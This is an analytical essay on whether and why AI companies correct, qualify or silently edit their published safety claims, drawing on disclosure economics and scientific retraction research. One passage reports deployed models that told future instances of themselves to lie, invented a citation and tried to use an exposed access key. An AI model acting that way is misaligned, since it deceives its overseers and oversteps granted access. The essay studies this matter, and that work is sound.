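# Whether AI companies correct their own safety claims, and what pushes them to

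## What AI companies publish about safety and what counts as a correction

A safety claim is a published statement in which an AI company describes a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour, its safeguards or the company's own safety conduct. The best-known American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama and Muse) and xAI (Grok). Most of what outsiders know about the safety of these models comes from the companies' claims, because the companies hold the models, run most of the tests and keep the records. They also decide whether to correct a claim that turns out to be wrong. Commercial, reputational and legal pressures influence that decision, not always in the same direction.

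### The documents

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report safety tests and their results. It grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short note on a model's details, intended uses and test data. As Samadi recounts in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), companies have since come to use these documents to justify releases to the public, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the product around it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies mix the two levels in practice. Google and Meta usually still call their documents model cards.

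Company staff write the system card, which is normally published with the model and presents the findings behind the internal decision to release it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company insiders reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and then advises the leadership on whether to deploy it, as OpenAI explained when it revised its procedures in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, opens with the judgement that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity ability, then describes the extra protections OpenAI added in response.

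Other companies arrange the material differently. Google split its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a longer report and a supplement on methods, while Meta put its case for Muse Spark in a single Safety & Preparedness Report. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. The arrangement matters for corrections because a mistake in Google's longer report may also need fixing in the short card, which is the document Samadi expects to circulate.

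A risk report sets out a company's case for how much danger its models pose overall. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low risk of their employer's deployed models causing a catastrophe by acting on their own. The company now publishes such reports every three to six months, separately from its system cards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Those two also decide whether development and deployment go ahead. The company may redact passages from the public version, but it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.

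That policy is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, Google's the Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Companies revise these often; Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The frameworks consist largely of promises, and companies differ in what they promise the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies, found that OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named the abilities it tracks but did not commit to publishing system cards or other risk assessments.

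Company researchers also write papers under their own names and publish them when the results are ready, often as preprints (papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them). Other documents rely on these papers. For example, Anthropic promises in its framework to keep filters against weapons requests at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", a technique its researchers had described in a paper. If that paper overstated how well the filters worked, the promised protection would be weaker than it appears.

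The launch post is the short announcement on the company's website, and probably the only one of these documents that most customers and journalists read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out on the same day as the Astra card and repeats the card's seven headline points almost word for word. Some posts come out before the system card. OpenAI described Astra's cybersecurity safeguards before the launch and promised the card for later, so for a while readers had the claims without the evidence.

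### Four kinds of change

Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "The model refused 98% of 500 requests for help in making a nerve agent, more than its predecessor (95%), and we rate the risk of misuse as low." A month later, the company changes it.

A correction is a public, marked change to a claim that was wrong when the company made it. A qualification is a public change that narrows a claim or states it less confidently without calling it false. A withdrawal is a public statement that a claim or promise no longer stands. A silent edit is an unmarked change to a published claim.

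| Kind of change | What a reader of the card finds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correction | "Corrected 12 May: the model refused 89% of the requests, not 98%. Our scoring program counted blank answers as refusals." |
| Qualification | The 98% stays, with a note: "Added 12 May: every request was a single message in English. We did not test longer conversations." |
| Withdrawal | "12 May: we no longer stand by this result or the risk rating, and we are repeating the test." |
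| Silent edit | "The model refused 89% of 500 requests", with no note and the old publication date. |

The silent edit makes the card more accurate, but a customer who chose the model in April because of the 98% figure has no reason to check the card again. Someone who compares saved copies can see that the figure changed, but not whether the company was fixing a typo or responding to a failed test.

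Whether a qualification counts as a correction depends on what the original sentence would have led a reasonable reader to believe. In the table, the company knew in April that it had tested only single messages in English. A reader could fairly say that publishing the 98% figure without that limit was misleading from the start, and that the later qualification was a correction.

Many changes fit none of the four categories. In 2025, for example, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card with new tests of conversations about mental distress. The addendum provided evidence about an updated model and left the earlier claims unchanged.

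### Errors, overtaken results and dropped promises

*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves corrections for errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. Changes in scientific understanding and matters of debate do not count as errors, and belong in letters or new papers.

The same rule applies to the nerve-agent sentence. If the scoring program miscounted, the 98% was false in April and the company should publish a correction. If attackers find a way of wording requests in July that cuts refusals to 60%, the 98% is still a true report of the April test, so the company should publish an update, and perhaps a new risk rating, rather than a correction. If the card had also said "we will repeat this test every three months" and the company stopped after one round, it should openly withdraw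 that promise, even if the promise was sincere when it was made.

Anthropic provides examples of the last two. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that summarise its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explains that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from very low to low. It attributes the change to new evidence, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The dropped promise was in earlier versions of the framework, which committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, it argues, the most careful developers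 would fall behind while the least careful set the pace. Whether or not one accepts that reason, Anthropic withdrew the promise publicly.

Some revisions are harder to classify. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic also revised a past rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests). This looks like a response to new evidence, because the gap was newly discovered. But the gap itself was old, so a rating that assumed working filters was already wrong when it was published. A revision counts as a correction if the fact that made the claim wrong already existed at publication, even if the company learned of it later.

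### When an error is material

A material error is one that could change a reasonable reader's view of the risk or of the decision to release. A workable test is whether correcting the error would change a stated risk level, a release decision or a comparison between models.

Whether an error changes a comparison can matter more than its size. If the invented model's true refusal rate was 96%, it still beats its predecessor and the error is probably minor. If the rate was 94%, the predecessor did better. Real margins can be narrower. On its capability index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 167.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169.12. Anthropic argues that Sonnet stays below the higher danger thresholds partly because it is less capable than Opus. A two-point error could reverse that order, so it would be material, though it would not defeat the argument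 because Anthropic also cites other tests.

The test can miss problems that make a claim less trustworthy without changing what it says. If the 500 requests had leaked into the model's training data, the percentage, the rating and the comparison could all stay the same, but a reasonable reader would trust them much less. The test therefore has to consider what the company could have claimed had it known about the problem, even if it leaves its rating unchanged. Anthropic already applies a similar standard to redactions. It treats a report as significantly redacted if the missing passages are ones that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk.

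Outsiders can apply the test only if they can see how a result affected a decision. Samadi finds that the weaker release documents don't show this, because they give polished conclusions without the decision rule or the test conditions. Without the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a score of 89% would have stopped the release.

### The path of an error

The process of making and correcting a false claim has six steps, and it can stall at any of them. The company makes the claim, the claim contains an error, someone detects the error, the company decides what to do, it publishes a change, and the change reaches the people who relied on the original.

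A safety claim must be specific enough to be proved wrong before anyone can show that it needs correcting. Nobody can refute a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", because it specifies no test, failure rate or conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently rely on such disclaimers in the cards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

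Whether an error is caught depends on who can see the evidence. Staff can rerun a test, but outsiders mostly have the published numbers, which can mislead even an attentive reader. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A reader who finds different scores for the same model in two cards therefore cannot tell whether one is a mistake or the model was updated. More people can check the evidence inside a company. Anthropic, for example, shares each full risk report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. Outside evaluators (organisations that test models or review safety arguments) can also catch errors when a company gives them access.

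The decision whether to disclose an error is the step outsiders can see least, because a company that finds an error and keeps quiet leaves no trace of having decided anything. Written rules help only in part. Anthropic's framework requires each risk report to cover changes and lapses in safeguards since the previous report, decisions in that period to use certain new models internally, and changes to its safety goals and failures to meet them. This would cover a filter that was off for months, but it doesn't clearly cover a wrongly scored test. If staff report a breach that proves real and involves a material safety risk, the company promises to tell its board, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

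Even when a company publishes a correction, readers of the original claim may not see it. Anthropic generally reports deviations from its described safeguards in its next risk report, which may come up to six months later. Unless the company also marks the old report, someone who reads only that report will not learn of the deviation.

A claim may also have been repeated outside the document where it is corrected. The overview in the Astra card now includes a sentence on how "evaluation awareness" (a model's recognising that it is being tested) limits the alignment results, but OpenAI's launch-day post did not include that sentence. Companies also use claims about one model to support claims about another. Anthropic reasons that because Opus 5.5 did not cross its higher threshold for automated AI research, the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do not cross it either. An error in the Opus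 finding would therefore affect the conclusions about all three models, and a note in the Opus card alone would reach only some of the people who rely on that finding.

### How journals handle it

In academic publishing, someone outside the author's employer decides whether to correct a paper. A journal editor can issue a correction, a retraction if the findings no longer hold, or an expression of concern, which warns readers while the facts are still unclear. The Royal Society's *Correcting the literature* requires a correction for anything that changes the data or the scientific meaning. ICMJE's minimum standards also require a notice that details the changes, a new version with dates, an archive of all earlier versions, and a prominent pointer from each old version to the newer one.

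Journal editors can retract a paper without the author's consent. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that under the revised guidelines, uncooperative authors or institutions should not delay a retraction. COPE set no deadline because it considered cases too varied. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, called that too vague and wanted notices published within a few weeks of the decision to retract.

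Journals can correct articles but often do not. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* followed 243 problematic articles on a type of brain haemorrhage. By July 2025 journals had corrected 55 of them and retracted 19, and most of the rest carried no notice. Journals also change articles without saying so. In *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) collected 163 cases, surely a small share of the total, since such changes come to light mainly when somebody compares two versions. The publisher Elsevier told them that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but they then documented articles in which it had swapped images without one. The retractions came four to twelve months after readers spotted the change.

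Most company safety documents have no such editor. Research papers come closest to having one. Preprint servers keep every earlier version with its date, and a paper that goes on to a journal gets an editor there. If a paper stays a preprint, its author remains in charge of corrections. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) reported that moderators prompted corrections or retractions for fewer than 0.1% of submissions. The company is the author, publisher and editor of its system cards, launch posts and frameworks. Anthropic's plans for outside review of its risk reports would let reviewers publish their disagreements, but the company would still control the final text of the reports.

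## Why a company would correct an error or stay silent

When a company finds an error in its own system card, no editor can make it publish a notice. Some employees will want to correct the card simply because it is wrong. Whether they succeed depends partly on how much the company expects admitting the error to hurt it, compared with staying silent.

### The basic calculation

Let C be the cost of admitting the error now, p the chance that outsiders find it if the company says nothing, L the loss if they do find it, and B the gain in trust from candour. Silence costs pL on average. Admission costs C, less whatever trust it earns. So the company gains from correcting when

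C < pL + B

If C = 2, L = 10 and B = 0, in millions of dollars of lost profit, the company gains from correcting only if p is above 0.2. (The numbers in this and the later worked examples are illustrative.) If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the error, silence costs $1 million on average and admission costs $2 million, so the company keeps quiet. If they have a 50% chance, silence costs $5 million on average, so the company does better to admit the error.

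In general the threshold for p is (C − B)/L. A few variations show how far it can move.

| Situation | C | L | B | Company corrects if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Readers give some credit for candour | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Credit covers the whole cost | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Trivial error | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Serious error, but the release stands | 6 | 60 | 0 | 0.10 |
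| Serious error that would force the company to pull the model | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |

A company does not automatically have more reason to admit a bigger error. If C and L grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. Companies often leave trivial errors uncorrected because even a short notice takes some work and nobody would be very angry to discover the omission. It is more worrying when an error undermines the decision to release a model. Such an error is material by any definition, but admitting it may do the company so much harm that it would rather risk discovery.

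L also has to be larger than C for the threat of discovery to matter. If readers react the same way to a correction forced by a journalist as to one the company volunteered, L equals C, and without any credit for candour the company does best to wait and hope nobody finds the error. The extra penalty for having hidden something makes early correction worthwhile.

The company can also correct the error silently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone compares saved copies and notices, and that the loss would again be 10. The expected loss is then 1, half that of an open correction. It is also lower than the expected loss from leaving the error in place if outsiders have more than a 10% chance of finding it. A company that considers only these losses will therefore edit silently unless people regularly check old versions of its pages.

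People within a company have different incentives, which the calculation ignores by treating the company as one decision-maker. A manager who expects to leave before the error comes out has less to fear from staying silent. The research team that made the mistake suffers most of the embarrassment of admitting it, while any gain in trust goes to the whole company. Division of labour can make this worse, because the people best placed to notice an error may not be the ones who decide whether to correct it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication.

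### What the terms stand for at an AI company

How much a company loses by admitting an error depends heavily on timing. If staff find a scoring error a week before launch, they can easily fix the number, but repeating the test may delay the release. After launch, the company has to contradict a claim that customers and journalists have already repeated. Competition over benchmarks (standard tests that let readers compare models) makes admitting an error even harder. Forlini notes that topping the rankings helps companies win customers and sometimes helps them hire engineers. A correction that removes a model's lead is therefore especially damaging to the company.

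Rivals also have a motive to check a company's numbers, as do customers whose engineers test models before buying, and this raises p. But p varies greatly between claims. Anyone with access to a model can send it a few hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals, but outsiders cannot check a statement about what happened during training or about a test on an internal version without safeguards.

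For claims like those, p depends mostly on staff. Employees who care about safety can argue for a correction, resign if there isn't one, or talk to a reporter. Some will know things that the company has denied. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model. After leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that the company had "fudged" the results. The scores measured capability rather than safety, but the company had the same reason to worry about what former staff might say. Employees who own shares also have a reason to oppose a correction, because they lose money if an admission lowers the shares' value.

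Investors also give a company reasons both to correct an error and to stay silent. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to avoid bad news. But an error that surfaces after the sale could anger investors who bought shares because of the false claim, and may have legal consequences. A careful finance department might therefore want to disclose the error well before the company prices its shares.

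The loss L includes only the company's own losses, though much of the harm may fall on others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agencies pay for the accident. The supplier benefits from a safer model only through the access fees it can negotiate, so it captures only part of the value of its safety work and may do too little. Tsoy assumes that accidents do not directly damage the supplier's reputation, which is too pessimistic for a company as well known as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, since a supplier would bear an even smaller share of that harm.

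A brand built on safety raises nearly every term. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, would lose more than most companies if outsiders caught it hiding a safety error, and it might earn more trust by disclosing one voluntarily. But admitting an error is also more awkward for a company with this brand, so C rises too. The net effect depends on whether buyers judge a company's care by how few errors it makes or by whether it reports them.

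Regulators can also encourage either correction or silence. An agency that punishes concealment raises L, while one that investigates after every admission raises C.

The benefit of candour is the hardest factor to estimate, and it probably varies with circumstances. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving its models, OpenAI disclosed six more from the previous six months. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes models that told future instances of themselves to lie, invented a citation and tried to use an exposed access key. OpenAI also said it would publish such reports sooner, even if it had not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. A company that has recently lost trust has more to gain from such disclosures. Publishing six reports together also limits the bad press to one round, and each report becomes less newsworthy once they are routine. OpenAI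 was disclosing its models' behaviour rather than correcting false claims, so the reports show that it is willing to publish bad news, but not necessarily to admit that it was wrong.

### When silence gives a company away

Under the assumptions so far, silence harms a company only if someone discovers the error. Two classic economics papers challenge this on the grounds that readers can draw conclusions from silence itself.

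*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but can be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the true number.

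In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that those who stay silent average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grade. That lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and the process repeats down to the lowest grade.

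The argument would make companies correct their safety claims almost automatically, but only if readers assumed that any old system card without a recent note saying it was rechecked was badly wrong. That assumption is unreasonable, because the company may never have rechecked the card. If readers did make it, a company that rechecked a card and found it sound would say so, and a company with a small error would admit it rather than have people suspect a large one.

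*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information even when revealing it would not help competitors. Investors cannot tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have any.

A company can hide more bad results when outsiders are less sure that it rechecked its claim. Suppose a company that rechecks learns how well the claim held up on a scale from 0 to 100, with every result equally likely, and wants readers to believe the highest figure possible. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the company never rechecked, a company that did will hide any result below about 41. That cutoff falls to 24 if readers put the chance at 10%, and to 9 if they put it at 1%.

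Dye's explanation seems to fit errors that surface after publication fairly well, because outsiders seldom know whether anyone has rechecked the data. It fits launch-day results less well. Readers know that a company has tested a new model for help with biological weapons, so they can reasonably be suspicious if the system card omits the result. Smith argues that when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it explains their silence better than outsiders' doubt about what they know.

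Even a modest drawback to publishing is enough to stop the unravelling. On the same 0-to-100 scale, suppose readers are certain that the company has rechecked, but publishing the result does it as much harm as losing 10 points of esteem. It will then publish only results above 20. A company with a result of 15 would be left with the equivalent of 5 points if it published, but 10 if it stayed silent, because readers would assume its result was the average for silent companies.

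The argument in both classic papers also depends on buyers being able to check what sellers tell them. Grossman limits it to facts that a third party can verify cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not count, because nobody can say exactly what would make it true. Among safety claims, a refusal rate on a public set of questions is checkable, but "our safeguards are robust" is as vague as the doctor's claim. Many claims that look precise fall in between, such as an exact percentage from an internal test that outsiders can't rerun. OpenAI used such a test to measure how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's system card doesn't give the number of test items.

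Milgrom also notes that the main result holds only if buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no AI company can currently prove to the public. When buyers can take in only a limited number of findings, Milgrom shows that the salesman will report the most favourable ones. A launch post with a handful of headline results has the same limit, and a correction will rarely be among the most favourable findings a company has to report. Readers could protect themselves by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst result in the post.

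In practice people are often less suspicious than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which one player held information and could show it to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the other players did not distrust silence enough unless they repeatedly saw how their guesses about the information turned out. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected more trusting partners withheld more. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

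Companies also have more than one kind of reader. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a firm may do best to say nothing when it doesn't know what its audience wants. Suppose a company discovers that its model refuses fewer chemistry questions than the company claimed. A biosecurity researcher would see a weaker safeguard, but a drug company tired of needless refusals might be pleased. When audiences disagree like this, silence is no longer a clear sign of bad news.

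Together, these objections rule out automatic correction, but they don't show that companies hide most of their errors. Smith notes that managers of listed companies volunteer bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps because those models assume managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they wait.

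### Errors that flatter the model and errors that harm it

Suppose a scoring bug makes a model look less safe than it is, so that the refusal rate on its card is 89% when the true rate is 98%. Correcting this error improves the model's image, so C is negative and the company gains from a correction even if no outsider would ever notice the error. If the bug instead makes the model look safer than it is, the base case applies, and the company corrects the error only when discovery is likely enough. The company may therefore correct one mistake and leave another uncorrected, even if the two are the same size and look equally honest, without anyone there deciding to deceive.

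Companies probably treat flattering and unflattering errors differently even before they decide what to report. Researchers tend to look harder for a flaw in the test when a result is disappointing than when it is good. If so, companies catch most unflattering errors before publication, and the errors left in system cards are mostly flattering. An honest company's corrections should then make its models look worse more often than better. An even split would look fair but might be a sign of selective reporting.

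Revising a test score upwards can make a company look better or worse, and it isn't always obvious which. A high score on a hacking test, for example, suggests both a better product and a more dangerous one. A company that sells to security teams may be glad to raise the score, but not if the new score would cross a threshold in its own safety framework and require expensive safeguards. Anyone studying corrections would have to record which decision or sales pitch the original score supported.

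To establish that companies are faster to fix errors that make them look worse, a researcher would need to know whether each error hurt or helped the company, when the company learned of it, and when and how the company made any change. The delay should be measured from when the company learned of the error, because outsiders may take longer to find one kind than the other. The researcher would also need to know about errors that nobody corrected, so independent testers would have to rerun a random sample of published results. Suppose they reran 400 and found 40 errors, 20 that hurt the company and 20 that helped it. If the company had already corrected 15 of the errors that hurt it and only 5 of those that helped it, and had known about all 40 for a similar time, selective correction would be the obvious explanation.

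No public dataset of this kind exists for AI companies. A single episode can't substitute for one, and the best-documented episode is ambiguous because OpenAI changed several of its Astra scores around the launch, raising some and lowering others, and later reversed some of the changes.

### Not looking in the first place

A company that doesn't look for errors in its safety claims can keep a clean record without deciding to hide anything. The incentives to look for errors differ from the incentives to report them, and can be weaker even at a company that would correct every error it found.

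Suppose there is a 10% chance that a published claim is wrong and, if it is, a 30% chance that outsiders find out. If they do, the company loses 10 if it knew and said nothing, but only 4 if it didn't know, because people are more forgiving of an honest mistake. If the company admits the error itself, it loses 2, as before.

If the company never checks, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.3 × 4, or 0.12. If it checks, it finds the error one time in ten and corrects it, because admission costs 2 and silence has an expected cost of 3. Its expected cost is then 0.1 × 2, or 0.20, plus the cost of checking. So a company that would correct an error it found still saves money by not looking for one.

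A rule that requires companies to disclose only the errors they know about gives them a reason not to look for errors, and they may investigate less as a result. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) raises a similar concern that mandatory reporting may change which tests companies choose to run. A rule that required companies to repeat certain tests on a schedule would avoid this problem, because companies could not choose to skip those tests.

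Companies do have their own reasons to look for errors. They need accurate results to decide which safeguards work and whether the next model is ready, so an error misleads their engineers as well as the public. Finding a fault early is also usually cheaper than building more models on it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company is introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which suggests that it sees some value in hearing about problems. But these reasons apply mainly to tests that the company still uses. Once a model has been replaced, finding an error in its system card is of little use to the engineers, though customers may still be running the old model.

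A company that found no errors in its safety claims looks the same to outsiders as one that never checked or one that hid the errors it found. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many old results the company reran, who chose them, and what happened to the ones that failed to replicate.

### What rivals do

A company's best choice can depend on what it expects another company to do. Suppose two similar companies have each found a flattering error in their latest system cards. Each would lose 2 by admitting the error, or 3 on average by staying silent, from a 30% chance of losing 10. If there were only one company, it would correct the error.

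Now suppose that when only one company admits an error, some customers conclude that the other is safer and switch, which lowers the candid company's result by 3 and raises the silent company's by 3. Each cell of the table lists Company 1's result first and Company 2's second.

| | Company 2 corrects | Company 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 corrects | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| Company 1 stays silent | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

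The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. A company gets 0 instead of −2 if the other corrects, and −3 instead of −5 if the other stays silent. So both stay silent and lose 3 each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had corrected.

The result depends on how outsiders react. Suppose that one company's admission leads journalists and researchers to look for the same fault at the other, raising the silent company's chance of exposure from 30% to 80%. If it stays silent, it can then expect to lose 8 from exposure and gain 3 from switching customers, a net loss of 5. It would rather correct the error and lose 2. Each company then wants to do what the other does, so an industry could remain candid, or it could stay silent because no company wants to go first.

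If customers instead moved towards the candid company, correcting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The incentive to correct therefore depends on whether buyers punish or reward an admission, which is an empirical question. Companies should also find it easier to admit errors they share with rivals. If a popular benchmark has a faulty answer key, the company that announces it lowers its rivals' scores as well as its own.

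Ding models another way rivals can affect disclosure. A laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. If it warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it warns less often, and may stay silent when a less advanced one with the same evidence and the same cost of reporting would speak. In Ding's main numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find such a danger report it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

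Ding's model applies most directly to corrections that raise an estimate of danger. A company that says its AI is better at hacking than it first claimed also reveals that the AI is more capable, and readers may suspect the company of boasting. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A correction to a refusal rate reveals much less about a company's progress, so under Ding's model the company has less reason to withhold it.

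Ding also finds that rewarding companies for warnings can backfire, because larger rewards draw out more warnings but also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. In the example, raising the total benefit of reporting from 4 to 7 nearly doubles the number of warnings, but the rival then speeds up every time, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better, cutting the rival's response to each public warning from 61% to about 8% and making the overall reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The paper is purely theoretical, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. Still, it gives a reason to be careful about simply increasing B, at least for corrections that reveal how capable a model is.

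### Whether reputation is enough

Economists have long argued that market forces can make sellers keep their promises without help from the courts (e.g. Klein and Leffler, 1981, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*). The argument might apply to an AI company as follows. Suppose customers pay a little more to a company they trust, adding 1 unit a year to its income. If the company expects that to continue indefinitely and discounts future income at 10% a year, its reputation is worth 10 units today. Risking that reputation by staying silent about an error, to avoid a cost of 2 units, would make financial sense only if the chance of being caught were below 20%.

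The chance that an error is exposed may well be higher than it looks. AI companies release models every few months and need the same customers to believe them each time. Archives keep old versions of the companies' web pages, which is how Forlini reconstructed OpenAI's launch-day changes within about a day. Staff may also reveal errors. If each of the 200 or more employees who see Anthropic's full risk reports had a 0.2% chance of exposing a known error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be at least about 33%, enough to make correction worthwhile in the base case.

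The argument is much weaker if the company has a short horizon. Suppose its leaders believe that the next three years will decide which companies dominate AI, and that reputation will matter little afterwards. Three years of the same premium are worth only about 2.5 today, so the company would correct the error only if the chance of exposure were above 80%. People who run AI companies often talk as though they are in a race like this. If they mean it, we should expect them to value their reputations less than an ordinary firm would.

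The estimate of 33% also assumes that 200 people know about the error. If only two engineers know about a scoring bug, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Reputation also cannot make a company care about losses larger than its own value. A company worth 100 can lose at most 100, even if its false claim contributes to a disaster that costs the public 10,000. Finally, reputation penalises only the claims that outsiders can refute, so a company can protect its name by writing vaguer system cards as well as by making fewer errors.

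The argument that reputation pushes companies to correct errors is fairly convincing for claims that customers can test. Errors in those claims are likely to be exposed, and the customers who find them are people whose business the company will need again in a few months. The argument is unconvincing for claims that rest on internal tests, training records or models the public can't use, because few people can discover those errors and outsiders can't tell whether the company has looked for them. Much of what companies publish about their models' most dangerous abilities is of this kind.

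## Evidence on the price of admitting error and on pressure over publication

Nobody has measured how much an AI company loses by admitting an error in a safety claim. The closest measurements are of scientists who retracted papers and listed companies that corrected their accounts. There is more direct evidence on whether commercial interests affect what AI companies let their researchers publish.

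### What a retraction costs a scientist

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists mostly stop citing it, and they may also lose trust in the author's earlier work. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured both losses using the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. To study the earlier work, they took 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had no other retraction and had previously published 45,039 papers. They compared each earlier paper with papers from the same field and year that had gathered citations at a similar rate until the retraction, and attributed any later gap in citations to the retraction.

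When someone other than the authors reported the problem in a retracted paper, the authors' earlier papers each lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations, and the loss rose to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss. The retracted paper itself eventually lost more than 80% of its citations in both cases.

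Across the average author's 26 earlier papers, the 6.9% loss came to 2.36 citations a year, almost as many as the 2.88 that the retracted paper lost. A scientist who reported the error therefore lost about 2.9 citations a year, while one exposed by someone else lost about 5.2. Someone who cared only about citations would gain from reporting an error if the chance of exposure were above about 55%. The loss on earlier papers grows to 5.39 citations a year in the long run, which gives people with long careers ahead more reason to come forward. Even so, authors had reported the error themselves in only 312 of the database's 1,423 retractions, or 22%.

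These figures may overstate the reward for admitting error. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. A scientist who mixed up two samples is more likely to write to the journal than one who invented the data. Readers may therefore forgive the kind of error rather than reward the admission, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

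In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) separated honest mistakes from misconduct. They compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar colleagues who had not, and found that citations to the first group's earlier work fell by 10% on average. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for lesser-known ones in cases of fraud or misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake. If customers and researchers judge AI companies the same way, admitting an honest mistake would hurt a famous company's reputation no more than an obscure one's, but an exposed deception would hurt it more.

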